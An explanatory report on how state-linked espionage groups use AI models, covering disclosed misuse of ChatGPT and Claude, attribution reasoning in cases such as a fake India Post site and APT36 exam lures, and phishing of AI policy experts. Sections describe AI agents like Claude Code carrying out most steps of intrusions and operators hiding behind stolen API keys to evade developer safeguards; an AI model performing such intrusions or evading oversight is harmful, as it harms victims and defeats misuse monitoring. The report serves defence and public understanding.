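# How state-linked cyber espionage groups use AI: documented cases, phishing lures and the dual-use question

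## Cyber espionage, phishing and AI models: the background

Cyber espionage is the theft of information from computers, phones and online accounts, usually on behalf of a government. Most of it is the work of groups that investigators link to a particular state, with a stated degree of confidence. Security companies call such a state-linked group an advanced persistent threat (APT). Since at least 2023, some of these groups have used AI models, often the same commercial products that students and office workers use, to study their targets, draft deceptive messages and write code.

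The information that state-linked espionage groups look for depends on their government's interests. *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026) reports on a China-linked group that targeted American specialists in AI policy to learn about US strategy and regulation. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups, the North Korean group Kimsuky collects material on the Korean Peninsula, nuclear policy and sanctions. MITRE also describes an Iranian group, APT39, that broke into travel and telecommunications companies to track people whom Iran's intelligence ministry regarded as threats.

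Criminals and saboteurs use many of the same techniques as spies, but for different purposes. Another North Korean group, APT38, stole $81 million in the Bank of Bangladesh heist of 2016. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, attacked Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015 and 2016. Victims notice missing money or a blackout, but successful espionage may go undetected for years. These categories overlap in practice. MITRE lists a Chinese group, APT41, that spies for the state and also hacks for profit. Microsoft's guide to the names of hacking groups therefore defines a "nation-state actor" by who directs it, whatever the motive. Not all espionage is traced to a state. RedCurl, which MITRE describes as allegedly Russian-speaking, steals corporate files from banks, insurers and travel agencies, and MITRE does not link it to any government.

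### The course of an intrusion

Intrusions by Crimson Sandstorm, an Iranian group that Microsoft connects to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, are reasonably typical. The operators first choose a target, which has often been a company in the Middle East that runs other organisations' computer systems. A break-in at such a company can give them access to its customers.

The next step is the lure, the message, document or website that gets the target to act. Its theme is a subject the target already cares about, such as a job, an exam or a policy briefing. Writing lures for chosen people instead of sending them out in bulk is called spear phishing. For example, Crimson Sandstorm's operators befriend a target on social media, chat with them daily for months, and send harmless files so that the target gets used to opening them.

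The operators then send a file that installs an implant, malicious software that gives them lasting access to the device. The implant receives instructions and sends back results through a server or mailbox that the operators control; some of Crimson Sandstorm's implants did this by email. The operators use this channel to search for the information they want and copy it out. APT42, another Iranian group in MITRE's catalogue, copies data with open-source tools and with features already present on the victim's system.

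Many operations skip some of these stages. A fake sign-in page that captures a password gives access to a mailbox without an implant. Microsoft also observed Kimsuky operators posing as academic institutions and charities and writing to experts on North Korea, hoping to gather intelligence from their replies about foreign policy without needing a password or an implant.

### Language models, agents and safeguards

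A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This lets it answer questions, translate, summarise, and write text and code. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known examples. People mostly use them over the internet through an account, so the developer can see what the account asked for. Other models are free to download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately. Both kinds could appeal to a group whose victims speak another language, because they can translate and write in that language.

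An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without being told each step, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent asked to fix a faulty program will read the files, run the program, change a line and run it again until it works. Microsoft's March 2026 survey of how attackers use AI described such systems as planning steps, calling on tools, checking the results and adapting as they go. Breaking into a network is also largely a matter of trying something, reading the error message and trying something else, which is why attackers have used programming agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, in intrusions.

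Safeguards are measures a developer uses to limit misuse of its models. Google lists three for Gemini: classifiers (automatic filters), protections inside the model, and the closing of malicious accounts. Human investigators work alongside the filters. All of these measures are harder to apply because spies often need help with ordinary tasks. A request to translate a technical paper looks the same whoever sends it, so a developer may have to know who is behind the account to tell whether the request is malicious. Attackers also try to trick models into giving help that the models would otherwise refuse, which is known as jailbreaking.

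### Who publishes the evidence

Nearly everything the public knows about this subject comes from companies, and what a company can report depends on where it sits.

AI developers can study misuse through the accounts on their own models. Anthropic based one analysis on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. A developer can read what an operator asked for and, where an agent ran the commands, can follow much of the break-in. It cannot see what the same operator did with a competitor's model or a downloaded one, and it may never learn whether a phishing email fooled anyone.

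Public evidence of misuse also depends on what developers choose to release. Martin (2026) observed in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's September 2026 report gave no overall figures on the scale of misuse. Without such figures, the reported cases cannot show how common misuse is. Martin also quoted David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works at Google, as pointing out that the public knows spies used Claude only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed it. A developer that does not investigate will therefore appear to have less misuse than one that does.

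Security firms can examine victims' machines and, in rare cases, the attackers' servers. In June 2026 the firm Hunt.io found 13 servers based in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' own logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese operators had used both Claude Code and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for tasks that included making phishing pages. Neither developer could have seen all of this activity from the accounts on its own service. More often, a firm has only a finished lure or implant and must infer from traces in it whether AI was used to make it.

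A few companies both provide AI models and investigate break-ins. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, combines what the company sees on Gemini with what its Mandiant subsidiary finds when it investigates break-ins for clients. Such companies also sell security products, and Microsoft's March 2026 survey closes with advice on which of its own to turn on. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with how they characterize threats, but a weaker reason to doubt the specific facts they report.

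Governments see some of both, through their own networks and their intelligence services, but publish little. Their public statements mostly name a culprit, as when the United States and Britain attributed the SolarWinds compromise to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021. In the newest case, the *New York Times* reported on December 4, 2026, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-powered tool to breach several US agencies, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. Reuters could not confirm the account (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, The Jerusalem Post), and neither the White House nor the FBI immediately answered its questions. China has historically denied such accusations. No technical evidence for the breaches is public, but if the report is right, this is among the gravest cases so far.

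### The groups and their names

Each publisher has its own names for the groups. Microsoft uses weather terms, with Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. It uses "Storm" and a number as a temporary label for a cluster still under study. The security firm CrowdStrike uses animals, with Panda for China and Bear for Russia. Anthropic numbers what it calls generative threat groups, or GTGs. GTG-1002 is the Chinese state-sponsored group described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which covers an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025.

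| Group | Some other names | State |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 | Forest Blizzard, Fancy Bear | Russia (military intelligence, GRU) |
| APT29 | Midnight Blizzard, Cozy Bear | Russia (foreign intelligence, SVR) |
| GTG-20006 | Anthropic's label; consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Russia |
| Crimson Sandstorm | CURIUM, Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten | Iran (Revolutionary Guard) |
| APT42 | Overlaps with Magic Hound, also known as Charming Kitten | Iran |
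| Kimsuky | Emerald Sleet, Velvet Chollima | North Korea |
| Charcoal Typhoon | CHROMIUM, ControlX, RedHotel | China |
| Salmon Typhoon | SODIUM, APT4, Maverick Panda | China |
| Mustang Panda | Twill Typhoon, TA416 | China |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's label | China |
| APT36 | Transparent Tribe, Mythic Leopard, Storm-0156 | Pakistan (suspected) |

The aliases are approximate. MITRE warns that it does not offer them as exact matches, and the catalogues disagree. Microsoft treats Aquatic Panda as another name for Charcoal Typhoon, while MITRE lists the two separately. Microsoft and the Council on Foreign Relations' *APT 36* entry include SideCopy in APT36, but MITRE lists it as a separate Pakistani group. There is less dispute over whom APT36 works for. According to CrowdStrike's *Mythic Leopard* profile, the group likely serves the intelligence needs of the Pakistani state, mainly against targets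 in India.

### February 2024: the first five

The documented history begins on February 14, 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly named five state-affiliated groups that had been using OpenAI's services. Microsoft had tracked the groups' servers and accounts for years, and it shared its findings with OpenAI, which looked for signs of misuse on its own platform. The attribution therefore rested on earlier work, and the new finding was that the groups were using AI.

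Most of that use was routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes it as looking up public information, translating, finding coding errors and running basic coding tasks. Forest Blizzard, the Russian military group, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine. Salmon Typhoon, from China, had technical papers translated and asked about intelligence agencies and prominent people, using the model much like a search engine. When it asked for help with code that looked malicious, the model refused. Charcoal Typhoon, also Chinese, asked for scripts and translations, as well as text it could probably use to win a target's trust.

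Two of the five groups came closer to actual deception. Kimsuky, called Emerald Sleet in the disclosure, used the models to find think tanks and experts concerned with North Korea and then to draft material suited to phishing emails to such people. Crimson Sandstorm generated several phishing emails. One purported to come from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a feminism website the attackers had built. The group also asked for help with code, including ways to avoid detection.

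OpenAI closed the accounts. It judged that its models gave the groups "only limited, incremental capabilities". Outside experts had reached a similar conclusion in earlier tests, finding that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, added little to what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools. Microsoft had not found any significant attack that used the models it was watching, or any particularly new technique. Both companies based these judgements on what the groups asked the models to do. Neither reported that any of the emails had reached a target, let alone worked, and neither could assess the use of models it did not monitor.

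By November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers deploying malware that uses AI while it runs. In March 2026, however, Microsoft still found that most malicious use of AI was to produce text, code or media, while people chose the targets. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered the cyber operations that the company considered the most notable it had seen. It reported that AI directly carried out or coordinated a majority of them, while people still set the targets and reviewed what the AI stole.

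## What makes a group state-linked: the Pakistani youth laptop case

Attributing an operation means judging which operators carried it out, which country they worked from, and whether a state directed them. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), uses an invented case to show how much the answers can differ. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, is in Greece. From there he controls an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas and uses it to attack a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Two weeks earlier, the head of the crime group had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco facility. Investigators who identified every machine correctly would trace the attack to a computer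 in Greece. They would need other evidence to show that George was using it, and they still would not know whether the FSB, the crime group or George himself wanted the attack. Lin concludes that technical forensics alone cannot identify whom an intruder is acting for, and that naming that party is partly a legal and political decision.

Investigators do sometimes find evidence of state direction. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant connected a group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army, a case that Lin describes in detail. Much of the traffic came from internet addresses in Shanghai, and the operators' keyboards were mostly set to simplified Chinese. This evidence pointed to China, but Mandiant linked the group to the army on other grounds. The group stole from industries that China had declared strategic, and the unit had a similar mission, similar resources and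 the same location. Mandiant also found a memo about a special fibre-optic connection that the state-owned China Telecom had provided for national defence. Mandiant had high confidence in its conclusion but acknowledged one alternative, that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers might have been doing the same work right outside the unit's gates.

Holding a state legally responsible takes more than this kind of matching. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, separates technical attribution (where an operation came from and how it worked) from political attribution (a public accusation) and legal attribution (treating the conduct as the state's own). The conduct of a military or intelligence unit counts as the state's even if an officer exceeds orders, but not if an official hacks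 purely for private gain. Private hackers' conduct can count if they are exercising governmental authority given to them by law, or if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A United Nations expert group agreed in 2021 that launching an operation from a state's territory may not be enough by itself to attribute the operation to that state. When a security company calls a group state-linked, it is usually making a weaker claim than legal attribution.

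Investigators express how good their evidence is with a confidence level. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* gives definitions that the security company adapted from US intelligence:

| Level | What it generally means |
|---|---|
| High | Consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, few gaps, and little potential for deception |
| Moderate | Credible and plausible information that lacks enough quality or corroboration for a higher level |
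| Low | Fragmentary, dated or poorly corroborated information, or doubtful sources |

Even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. Confidence describes the evidence for a conclusion, as in "moderate confidence", while probability describes the chance that the conclusion is true, as in "likely". ICD 203, the US intelligence standard on the subject, bars analysts from combining the two in one sentence, according to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*.

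### The fake India Post site

*Turning Aid into Attack*, published by the security company CYFIRMA on March 25, 2025, covers a small case and presents all of the evidence for its attribution. CYFIRMA had found a website that imitated India's postal service. The site checked whether a visitor was using a phone or a computer and served a different trap to each.

Phone users got an Android app that posed as the official India Post app. It asked for access to contacts, location and stored files, then changed its icon to resemble the one for Google Accounts, which made it hard to find and remove. It searched for documents, images and audio files, collected the email accounts on the phone, and sent the data to an address that posed as Google Analytics. It also displayed a parcel-tracking page that led to the real India Post website. The app promoted an online casino called VivaGame, which is odd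 for a spying tool. The casino let people play for a while and then asked for their bank card details.

Computer users got a PDF with instructions for running a command that the site had copied to their clipboard. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix, and it relies on victims starting the infection themselves. The server the command contacted was no longer active when CYFIRMA investigated, so the company could not determine what Windows users would have received.

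CYFIRMA based its attribution on a few digital traces. The PDF's metadata gave a creation date in October 2024 and a time zone of +5, which is Pakistan's. Its author field read "PMYLS", the initials of the Prime Minister's Youth Laptop Scheme, a Pakistani government programme that gives laptops to students. The fake site's domain was registered a month after the PDF's creation date. The server that the command contacted also hosted an address imitating Indian government email, a tactic that CYFIRMA associates with "APT36 or Sidecopy". The company concluded with medium confidence that the attacker was APT36, the suspected Pakistani group.

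CYFIRMA's summary states that the laptop used to make the file belongs to the youth scheme, but the author field it found doesn't establish that. Office software commonly fills in that field from the user name on the computer, so the initials could have come from a scheme laptop that had them as its preset user name, or someone could have typed the five letters.

The lure was the Indian postal service, although the report's title, which refers to the "exploitation" of the scheme, could suggest that the scheme was the lure. The initials appeared only in the PDF's metadata, which few visitors would look at. CYFIRMA reported no use of AI in the website, the app or the PDF. Researchers have tied APT36 to AI-written malware and to an exam-themed lure in separate cases.

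### Other explanations for the clues

Even if the author field is genuine and the PDF came from a scheme laptop, the laptop's first owner may have had nothing to do with the site. Students can sell, lend or lose their laptops, and the preset user name may stay on the machine. If the laptop changed hands within Pakistan, the inference about the country still holds. The user name is also weak evidence of a government role. The government paid for the laptop, but the scheme is meant to give laptops to students, and a spy agency would have little need of one.

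Someone outside Pakistan could also have planted the metadata. After the Sony Pictures hack, *The Sony hacking scandal and the blame game* (The Japan Times, 2015) warned that language traces and working hours in a particular time zone could be faked to mislead investigators. A recent incident shows how little effort this takes. *From KMS Auto to Scareware* (Sudhan, September 2026) describes a break-in that began when someone ran a pirated tool for activating Windows. Over several days, the intruders added a cryptocurrency miner, remote-control software and finally a program that posed as ransomware. That program's metadata named APT36, its icon was a Pakistani flag, and its ransom note gave no way to pay, according to *Fake APT36 ransomware locks screens but encrypts nothing* (IntelFusions, 2026). Sudhan's company, K7, found the evidence for APT36 inconclusive and thought the episode looked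 more like a hoax.

The India Post clues are stronger evidence than the fake ransomware's label, which was displayed on the victim's screen. The initials of a laptop scheme are obscure, and nothing on the site drew attention to them. This makes forgery less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a careful forger would choose a clue that looks like an accident. No one has published evidence that the PDF's metadata was forged, but the possibility matters because two of CYFIRMA's main clues came from this one file.

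Even if the operators were Pakistani, they may not have been APT36. CYFIRMA wrote "APT36 or Sidecopy", and its report does not explain why it settled on the first. KPMG (2025), which counts SideCopy as part of APT36, reports that SideCopy concentrates on Windows, while APT36 typically targets Linux. That would suggest the Windows trap was SideCopy's, but the distinction is loose, since CYFIRMA lists Windows malware among APT36's usual tools. *Pakistani APTs Escalate Attacks on Indian Gov* (Prakki, 2024) describes SideCopy running three campaigns against Indian government bodies while its "parent" APT36 continued its own with different malware. Three months later, *Umbrella of Pakistani Threats* (Prakki, 2024) described converging tactics among the groups, which makes a fake government email address less useful for telling them apart.

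The casino is the hardest detail to reconcile with a spying operation. India's Press Information Bureau has described online betting apps that falsely promise large returns to persuade people to load money into a wallet. This type of fraud brought in more than ₹400 crore (4 billion rupees). VivaGame's request for card details looks similar. The operators may have been ordinary criminals, who also have reason to steal contacts and documents. They could also have been spies who were earning extra money or wanted the app to look like a common scam. CYFIRMA does not discuss these possibilities or identify any victims. Finding the app mainly on army officers' phones would suggest espionage much more strongly than finding it spread evenly among people waiting for parcels.

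By Sophos's definitions, moderate confidence seems fair for the country. It seems generous for APT36, because the only artefact that pointed to a group was a tactic that CYFIRMA itself attributes to two groups. None of the artefacts is direct evidence of whether the Pakistani state ordered the operation. The link to the state comes from APT36's record of spying on Indian government and military targets, so it depends on the operators being APT36.

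### A worked example

A calculation can show how much depends on whether the clues are independent. All of the numbers here are invented, and CYFIRMA published none.

Before opening the PDF, an investigator thinks the odds that the site's operators work from Pakistan are 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Each clue then changes the odds by its likelihood ratio: how many times more often the clue would turn up if the operators were in Pakistan than if they were elsewhere. Say the ratio is 5 for the time zone and 10 for the author field. The time zone gets the lower number because other places, including Uzbekistan and the Maldives, use +5 too. If the clues are independent, the investigator multiplies:

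odds = 1/4 × 5 × 10 = 12.5 to 1

probability = 12.5 / (12.5 + 1) ≈ 93%

Independence here means that, once the investigator knows whether the operators are in Pakistan, seeing one clue does not make the other any more likely. That is doubtful for two entries in the metadata of the same file. Anyone who took the trouble to type "PMYLS" would probably have set the clock to Pakistani time as well. If one forger could have planted both, the cautious course is to count them as a single clue with a ratio of 10:

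odds = 1/4 × 10 = 2.5 to 1

probability = 2.5 / (2.5 + 1) ≈ 71%

The chance of being wrong has risen from about 7% to about 29%, although the file is the same. The result also depends on how common forgery is. If planted Pakistani labels were so widespread that the combined clue had a ratio of only 3, the probability that the operators were in Pakistan would be about 43%, and the investigator should doubt that they were.

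These figures concern only the country, and attributing the site to a named group adds further uncertainty. If 60% of the Pakistani operators who might build such a site belonged to APT36, even the optimistic 93% for Pakistan would fall to about 56% for APT36. Neither the 93% nor the 71% reflects any evidence about whether a state gave orders, and more time-zone metadata would not change that.

### GTG-10007: known operators, unknown sponsor

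In September 2026 Anthropic described a case in which it had learned a good deal about the people involved but much less about whom they were working for.

The operators of GTG-10007 spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Investigators who have only a PDF almost never learn this much about the operators.

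The group used Claude to run several lines of work at once, some of which continued while the operators were away. It targeted roughly fifty organisations, including schools, energy companies, hospitals and government agencies in several regions. It took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also searched for flaws in security products and network equipment. In one month, one line of that research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about.

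The best evidence for a state customer is what the group collected. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule and gathered publicly accessible material, including military doctrine, regional defence reporting, and contract notices from US military and government sites. Another system summarised and scored the results in the style of intelligence reports and sent digests to a distribution portal. Anthropic judged that the collection matched state intelligence priorities. Two students would have little obvious use for a regular digest of foreign military doctrine, and the portal suggests that other people were reading it.

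The choice of victims is evidence against a state link. Although the automated systems scanned targets around the world, Anthropic found that the operators confined their hands-on intrusions to victims in China. (The Southeast Asian records are hard to reconcile with that finding unless the automated systems retrieved them.) A foreign intelligence service does not normally need students to break into companies in its own country. Crime, practice or building a portfolio for a job interview would each explain those intrusions more simply.

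Domestic victims do not rule out a state employer, though. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a US Treasury claim that two hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry stole data from an Iranian telecommunications company in 2025. The Treasury also said that members of their group sometimes put their own profits first. Uren notes that the Treasury offered no corroboration, and wonders why the claim was buried in a long press release. If it is true, the same people worked for a state and stole from a company in that country. GTG-10007 could similarly have been a contractor with a sideline, or a group of freelancers who gathered intelligence in the hope of selling it.

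Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name an agency that commissioned it. The published evidence identifies the operators and the country fairly well, and it makes the state's role a reasonable suspicion. Legally attributing the work to China would require evidence that the state instructed, directed or controlled it, such as a contract, a payment or a list of tasks.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* made the case look simpler by introducing the group as two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated "exploit foundry", though it says further down that undergraduates did only part of the work. Anthropic identified two undergraduates among several operators. If the two had worked alone, the case would be strong evidence that AI can replace a professional team, but they may have been junior staff in a larger group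 with shared tools and a readership.

### Sophistication as a clue

Anthropic argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Investigators have long treated advanced tools and well-run operations as a sign of state involvement, because few others had the resources for them. But Anthropic says that a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

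In terms of the worked example, Anthropic is saying that the likelihood ratio of sophistication has fallen towards 1. A clue with a ratio of 1 is equally common whoever is responsible, so it doesn't change the odds. The cases show that such campaigns are now possible without a state, so it is no longer safe to infer state involvement from sophistication. But Anthropic reported only its most notable cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how far the ratio has fallen or what share of sophisticated operations now comes from students, criminals or hacktivists. If states still carry out most of these operations, sophistication remains a clue, though a weaker one.

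Other kinds of evidence remain. *Six signals for threat attribution* lists the victim, the intent behind the targeting, tradecraft (an operator's working habits), tools, traces of identity, and infrastructure. Skill shows mainly in tools and tradecraft. Anthropic connects GTG-20006 to Russia's Midnight Blizzard, and its attribution drew on the operator's Russian, an online handle, working habits, and a target list dominated by Ukraine and its drone suppliers. A capable criminal with the same AI model could copy the tools but would have little reason to spend months targeting Ukrainian officials' email.

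AI may also weaken some of these signals. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* advises analysts to rely on patterns that recur across campaigns, because attackers plant false flags and imitate one another. Uren expects such patterns to become much harder to find, citing SilkParasite, a suspected Chinese group whose varied malware shows signs of AI assistance. Attackers can also disguise the accounts that AI developers are able to inspect. Anthropic found that the hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, which made the activity look like that of the keys' legitimate owners.

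## National themes as lures: exams, universities and official business

The fake India Post site used the theme of parcel delivery, which is familiar to almost everyone in India, to get people to install a spying app. A lure's theme is separate from the institution the attackers impersonate, the sector their targets work in, and the tool that wrote the text, although a short news report can easily blur these distinctions.

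Phishing emails sent to universities do not have to be about education. In July and August 2025, a China-aligned group known as TA415 sent emails about US-China economic relations to American government bodies, think tanks and academic organisations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the operators posed as the chair of the US House committee on competition with China and as the US-China Business Council. Training that warns staff only about messages on students and courses would not prepare them for such emails.

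Education-themed lures can also target people outside education. *UNG0002* (Singha, 2025) describes a hacking group that sent out CVs of invented computer science students. Such CVs would mainly interest employers, and the group's targets included software and gaming companies.

AI-themed lures can similarly be mistaken for AI-written ones. In May 2024, Chinese-speaking hackers sent an AI-themed email to fewer than ten people connected to one US AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Neither the email's theme nor its targets' work in AI is evidence that a model wrote it.

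Spies often choose themes that matter in one country or are in the news. CyberScoop reported that Mustang Panda, the Chinese group also known as TA416, used the prospect of European troops going to Greenland as a lure in its campaigns in Europe through early 2026. Exams and government notices are useful for longer because they recur every year.

### APT36's exam notices

In December 2025 the suspected Pakistani group APT36 used a language exam as a lure to target Indian officials. CYFIRMA's *APT36* (2025) describes an emailed archive named after the December sitting of the Japanese-Language Proficiency Test. The archive contained a Windows shortcut disguised as a PDF. Clicking on it opened a harmless PDF and installed an implant in the background. The implant let the operators take screenshots, copy documents and control the computer, and it adapted to whichever antivirus product it found.

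A Japanese-language exam is an odd lure for Indian officials, and CYFIRMA does not explain why they would expect mail about it. APT36 may have had particular students of Japanese in mind, or it may have reused a lure prepared for someone else. The shortcut's creation date was in March 2025, almost nine months before CYFIRMA first saw the file, which would fit reuse, though such dates are easy to fake. Anyone who had registered for the exam had good reason to be suspicious. The archive's name referred to an online exam, but candidates take this test in person, normally on the first Sunday of December, and CYFIRMA first observed the file after that, on December 15.

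CYFIRMA attributes the campaign to APT36 but gives no confidence level, and it does not report how many people received the email or opened the file. Antoniuk's *Pakistan-linked hackers target Indian government, universities in new spying campaign* covers the same campaign. CYFIRMA lists academic institutions among the targets, but neither account names a university or describes a lure made for one.

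CYFIRMA first saw another campaign, against Indian government bodies, on January 25, 2026. CYFIRMA's *APT36* (2026) describes the campaign's archive as disguised as "examination-related documents". The examination theme is harder to confirm because the file names referred to approved documents and a brief, which would suit almost any government office, and the decoy PDF was password-protected and had no meaningful content.

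The group has also used official business as a theme. CYFIRMA's *APT36 Phishing Campaign Targets Indian Defense Using Credential-Stealing Malware* (2025) describes PDFs sent to Indian defence staff. They showed a blurred page and a button that imitated the sign-in screen of the National Informatics Centre, the Indian government's IT agency. CYFIRMA thinks the PDFs were meant to look like government documents, though the file name looks more like a purchase order's. In December 2025 the bait was a government advisory, according to CYFIRMA's *APT36 LNK-BASED MALWARE CAMPAIGN LEVERAGING MSI PAYLOAD DELIVERY* (2025).

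CYFIRMA published its reports on the advisory and the language exam eleven days apart. In both campaigns the operators disguised a shortcut file as a PDF and showed the victim a harmless document. APT36 seems to keep its delivery method and change the subject, so the theme of a lure is poor evidence of who sent it. Another group used the same disguise against a university in China, so the delivery method is not unique to APT36 either.

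### Dragon Whistle: a university fitness test

*Operation Dragon Whistle*, published by the Indian security company Seqrite on May 20, 2026, describes an email to students and staff at Changzhou University in eastern China. The email was about the 2026 national student fitness test. Students who fail the test may not be able to graduate, so a notice about it is hard to ignore.

The attached archive contained a shortcut that opened a copy of the university's own notice, with the official seal, the names and direct phone numbers of real staff, and the number of a group on the Chinese chat service QQ. Seqrite thought that this much detail required insider knowledge or extensive research, but the attackers may simply have copied a notice meant for all students. The shortcut also started a chain of programs that loaded part of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that security testers use to simulate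 attacks and that real attackers often misuse. The attackers took less care with the email, which came from a free webmail account whose sender name was the Chinese character for "cow" written twice.

Seqrite attributes the operation with medium-high confidence to UNG0002, the group that sent out the student CVs. The name stands for "Unknown Group 0002", and Seqrite does not name a state behind the group. Its evidence includes techniques that match an earlier campaign, and machine identifiers that recur in the shortcut files.

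Seqrite has been inconsistent about where UNG0002 operates from. A July 2025 report by Seqrite's Singha placed the group in South-East Asia with high confidence, but elsewhere called it a threat from South Asia. In the Dragon Whistle report, Seqrite treats Chinese cloud hosting, a mail service rarely used outside China, and a domain registrar that usually checks Chinese identity documents as signs that the group is based in China. A foreign group could also have rented Chinese services to avoid standing out on a Chinese university's network.

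The medium-high confidence applies to the link with UNG0002, not to the group's country or who it works for, so the published evidence does not support counting Dragon Whistle as a state-linked case. Seqrite does not report how many people opened the file.

### Invitations to AI policy experts

In 2026, a China-linked group approached American AI policy specialists, using a more personal kind of official business as a lure. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), which calls the group TA419, was the first public report on it, according to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026). Mascellino adds that the group had been trying to steal passwords from US and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025.

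In February 2026, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to a think-tank analyst to ask for feedback on the US military's use of Claude, which was highly controversial at the time. From July 8, the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House science office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited people to join a fictitious AI policy committee or contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls.

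*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes a first email that contained no link and seemed designed to start a conversation. Only people who replied received a link, which led through several websites to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. The page passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft in real time, so the sign-in succeeded even when Microsoft asked for a one-time code. The attackers kept the session cookie, a small piece of data showing that a browser has already signed in. The cookie let them open the account without signing in again.

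*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (Reuters, 2026) identifies one of the targets as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at Penn. Someone posing as Parker invited him to join an AI policy project. He told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field about it and realised the sender was an impostor. Parker herself knew of two people who had received such messages.

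Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the campaign. It based its attribution on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure, and targets that match Chinese intelligence priorities. The targets are the weakest evidence, because other governments also want to know about future US export controls. Mascellino reports that Proofpoint thinks the campaigns likely support Chinese intelligence gathering. Otto notes that the company did not directly link them to the Chinese government or state whether any account was compromised.

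Suspected Chinese hackers had used this approach on a larger scale in 2025, when they posed as John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, and asked for comments on draft legislation. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports that the emails went to US agencies, business groups, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. People who work on policy routinely receive such requests and may see answering them as part of the job.

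### Jobs, scholarships and youth schemes

None of these campaigns used a government youth or scholarship scheme as its lure. In the India Post case, the laptop scheme appeared only in a file's metadata. Attackers may well have tried such a lure elsewhere, since applicants expect to open forms and send identity documents to officials they have never met.

The closest documented theme is a job offer. Microsoft reports that the North Korean groups Coral Sleet, Sapphire Sleet and Jasper Sleet often use job interviews or financial opportunities as bait. In the same account, it describes attackers using AI to extract the required skills, qualifications and wording from job adverts. The employers in such adverts are usually companies, so these cases only loosely resemble a national scheme.

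### Why familiar themes work

Themes work best when they match a message the target already expects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a university sends a genuine fitness notice to 20,000 students and attackers send a fake one to 200 of them. About 99% of the notices are genuine, so students are almost always right to trust them. But each of the 200 targets has received one genuine notice and one fake, so either notice has a 50% chance of being the fake, and the targets don't know they are among the 200.

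An official format adds to this trust, and checking the details may not expose the fraud. The staff names and phone numbers in the Changzhou notice were real, and Seqrite points out that students could have confirmed them through the university's public channels. Looking up a number would have reassured a student, but calling it to ask about the email could have exposed the fraud.

A deadline or a penalty gives people a reason to act before checking. The Changzhou lure relied on the fear of not graduating. The invitations to AI policy experts needed no threat because being asked to advise a committee is flattering and professionally useful. Asking for a reply first also helped the attackers, since anyone who answered had already partly accepted the story.

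There is little evidence of how well these themed lures work. Seqrite writes that the Changzhou theme significantly increased the chance that people would respond, but it gives no figures. To compare lures, researchers would need to know how many people received each one and how many opened it. Security firms that find a lure after the fact rarely know either number.

### What ministries and universities can do

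A ministry or university can make its notices easier to check by publishing them all in one place and announcing that place in advance. Its emails would then say only that a new notice is available. Recipients should open the site through their own bookmark or app rather than a link in the email, because attackers can copy websites too, as they did with India Post. If the institution never sends notices as attachments, recipients can treat any attached notice as suspicious.

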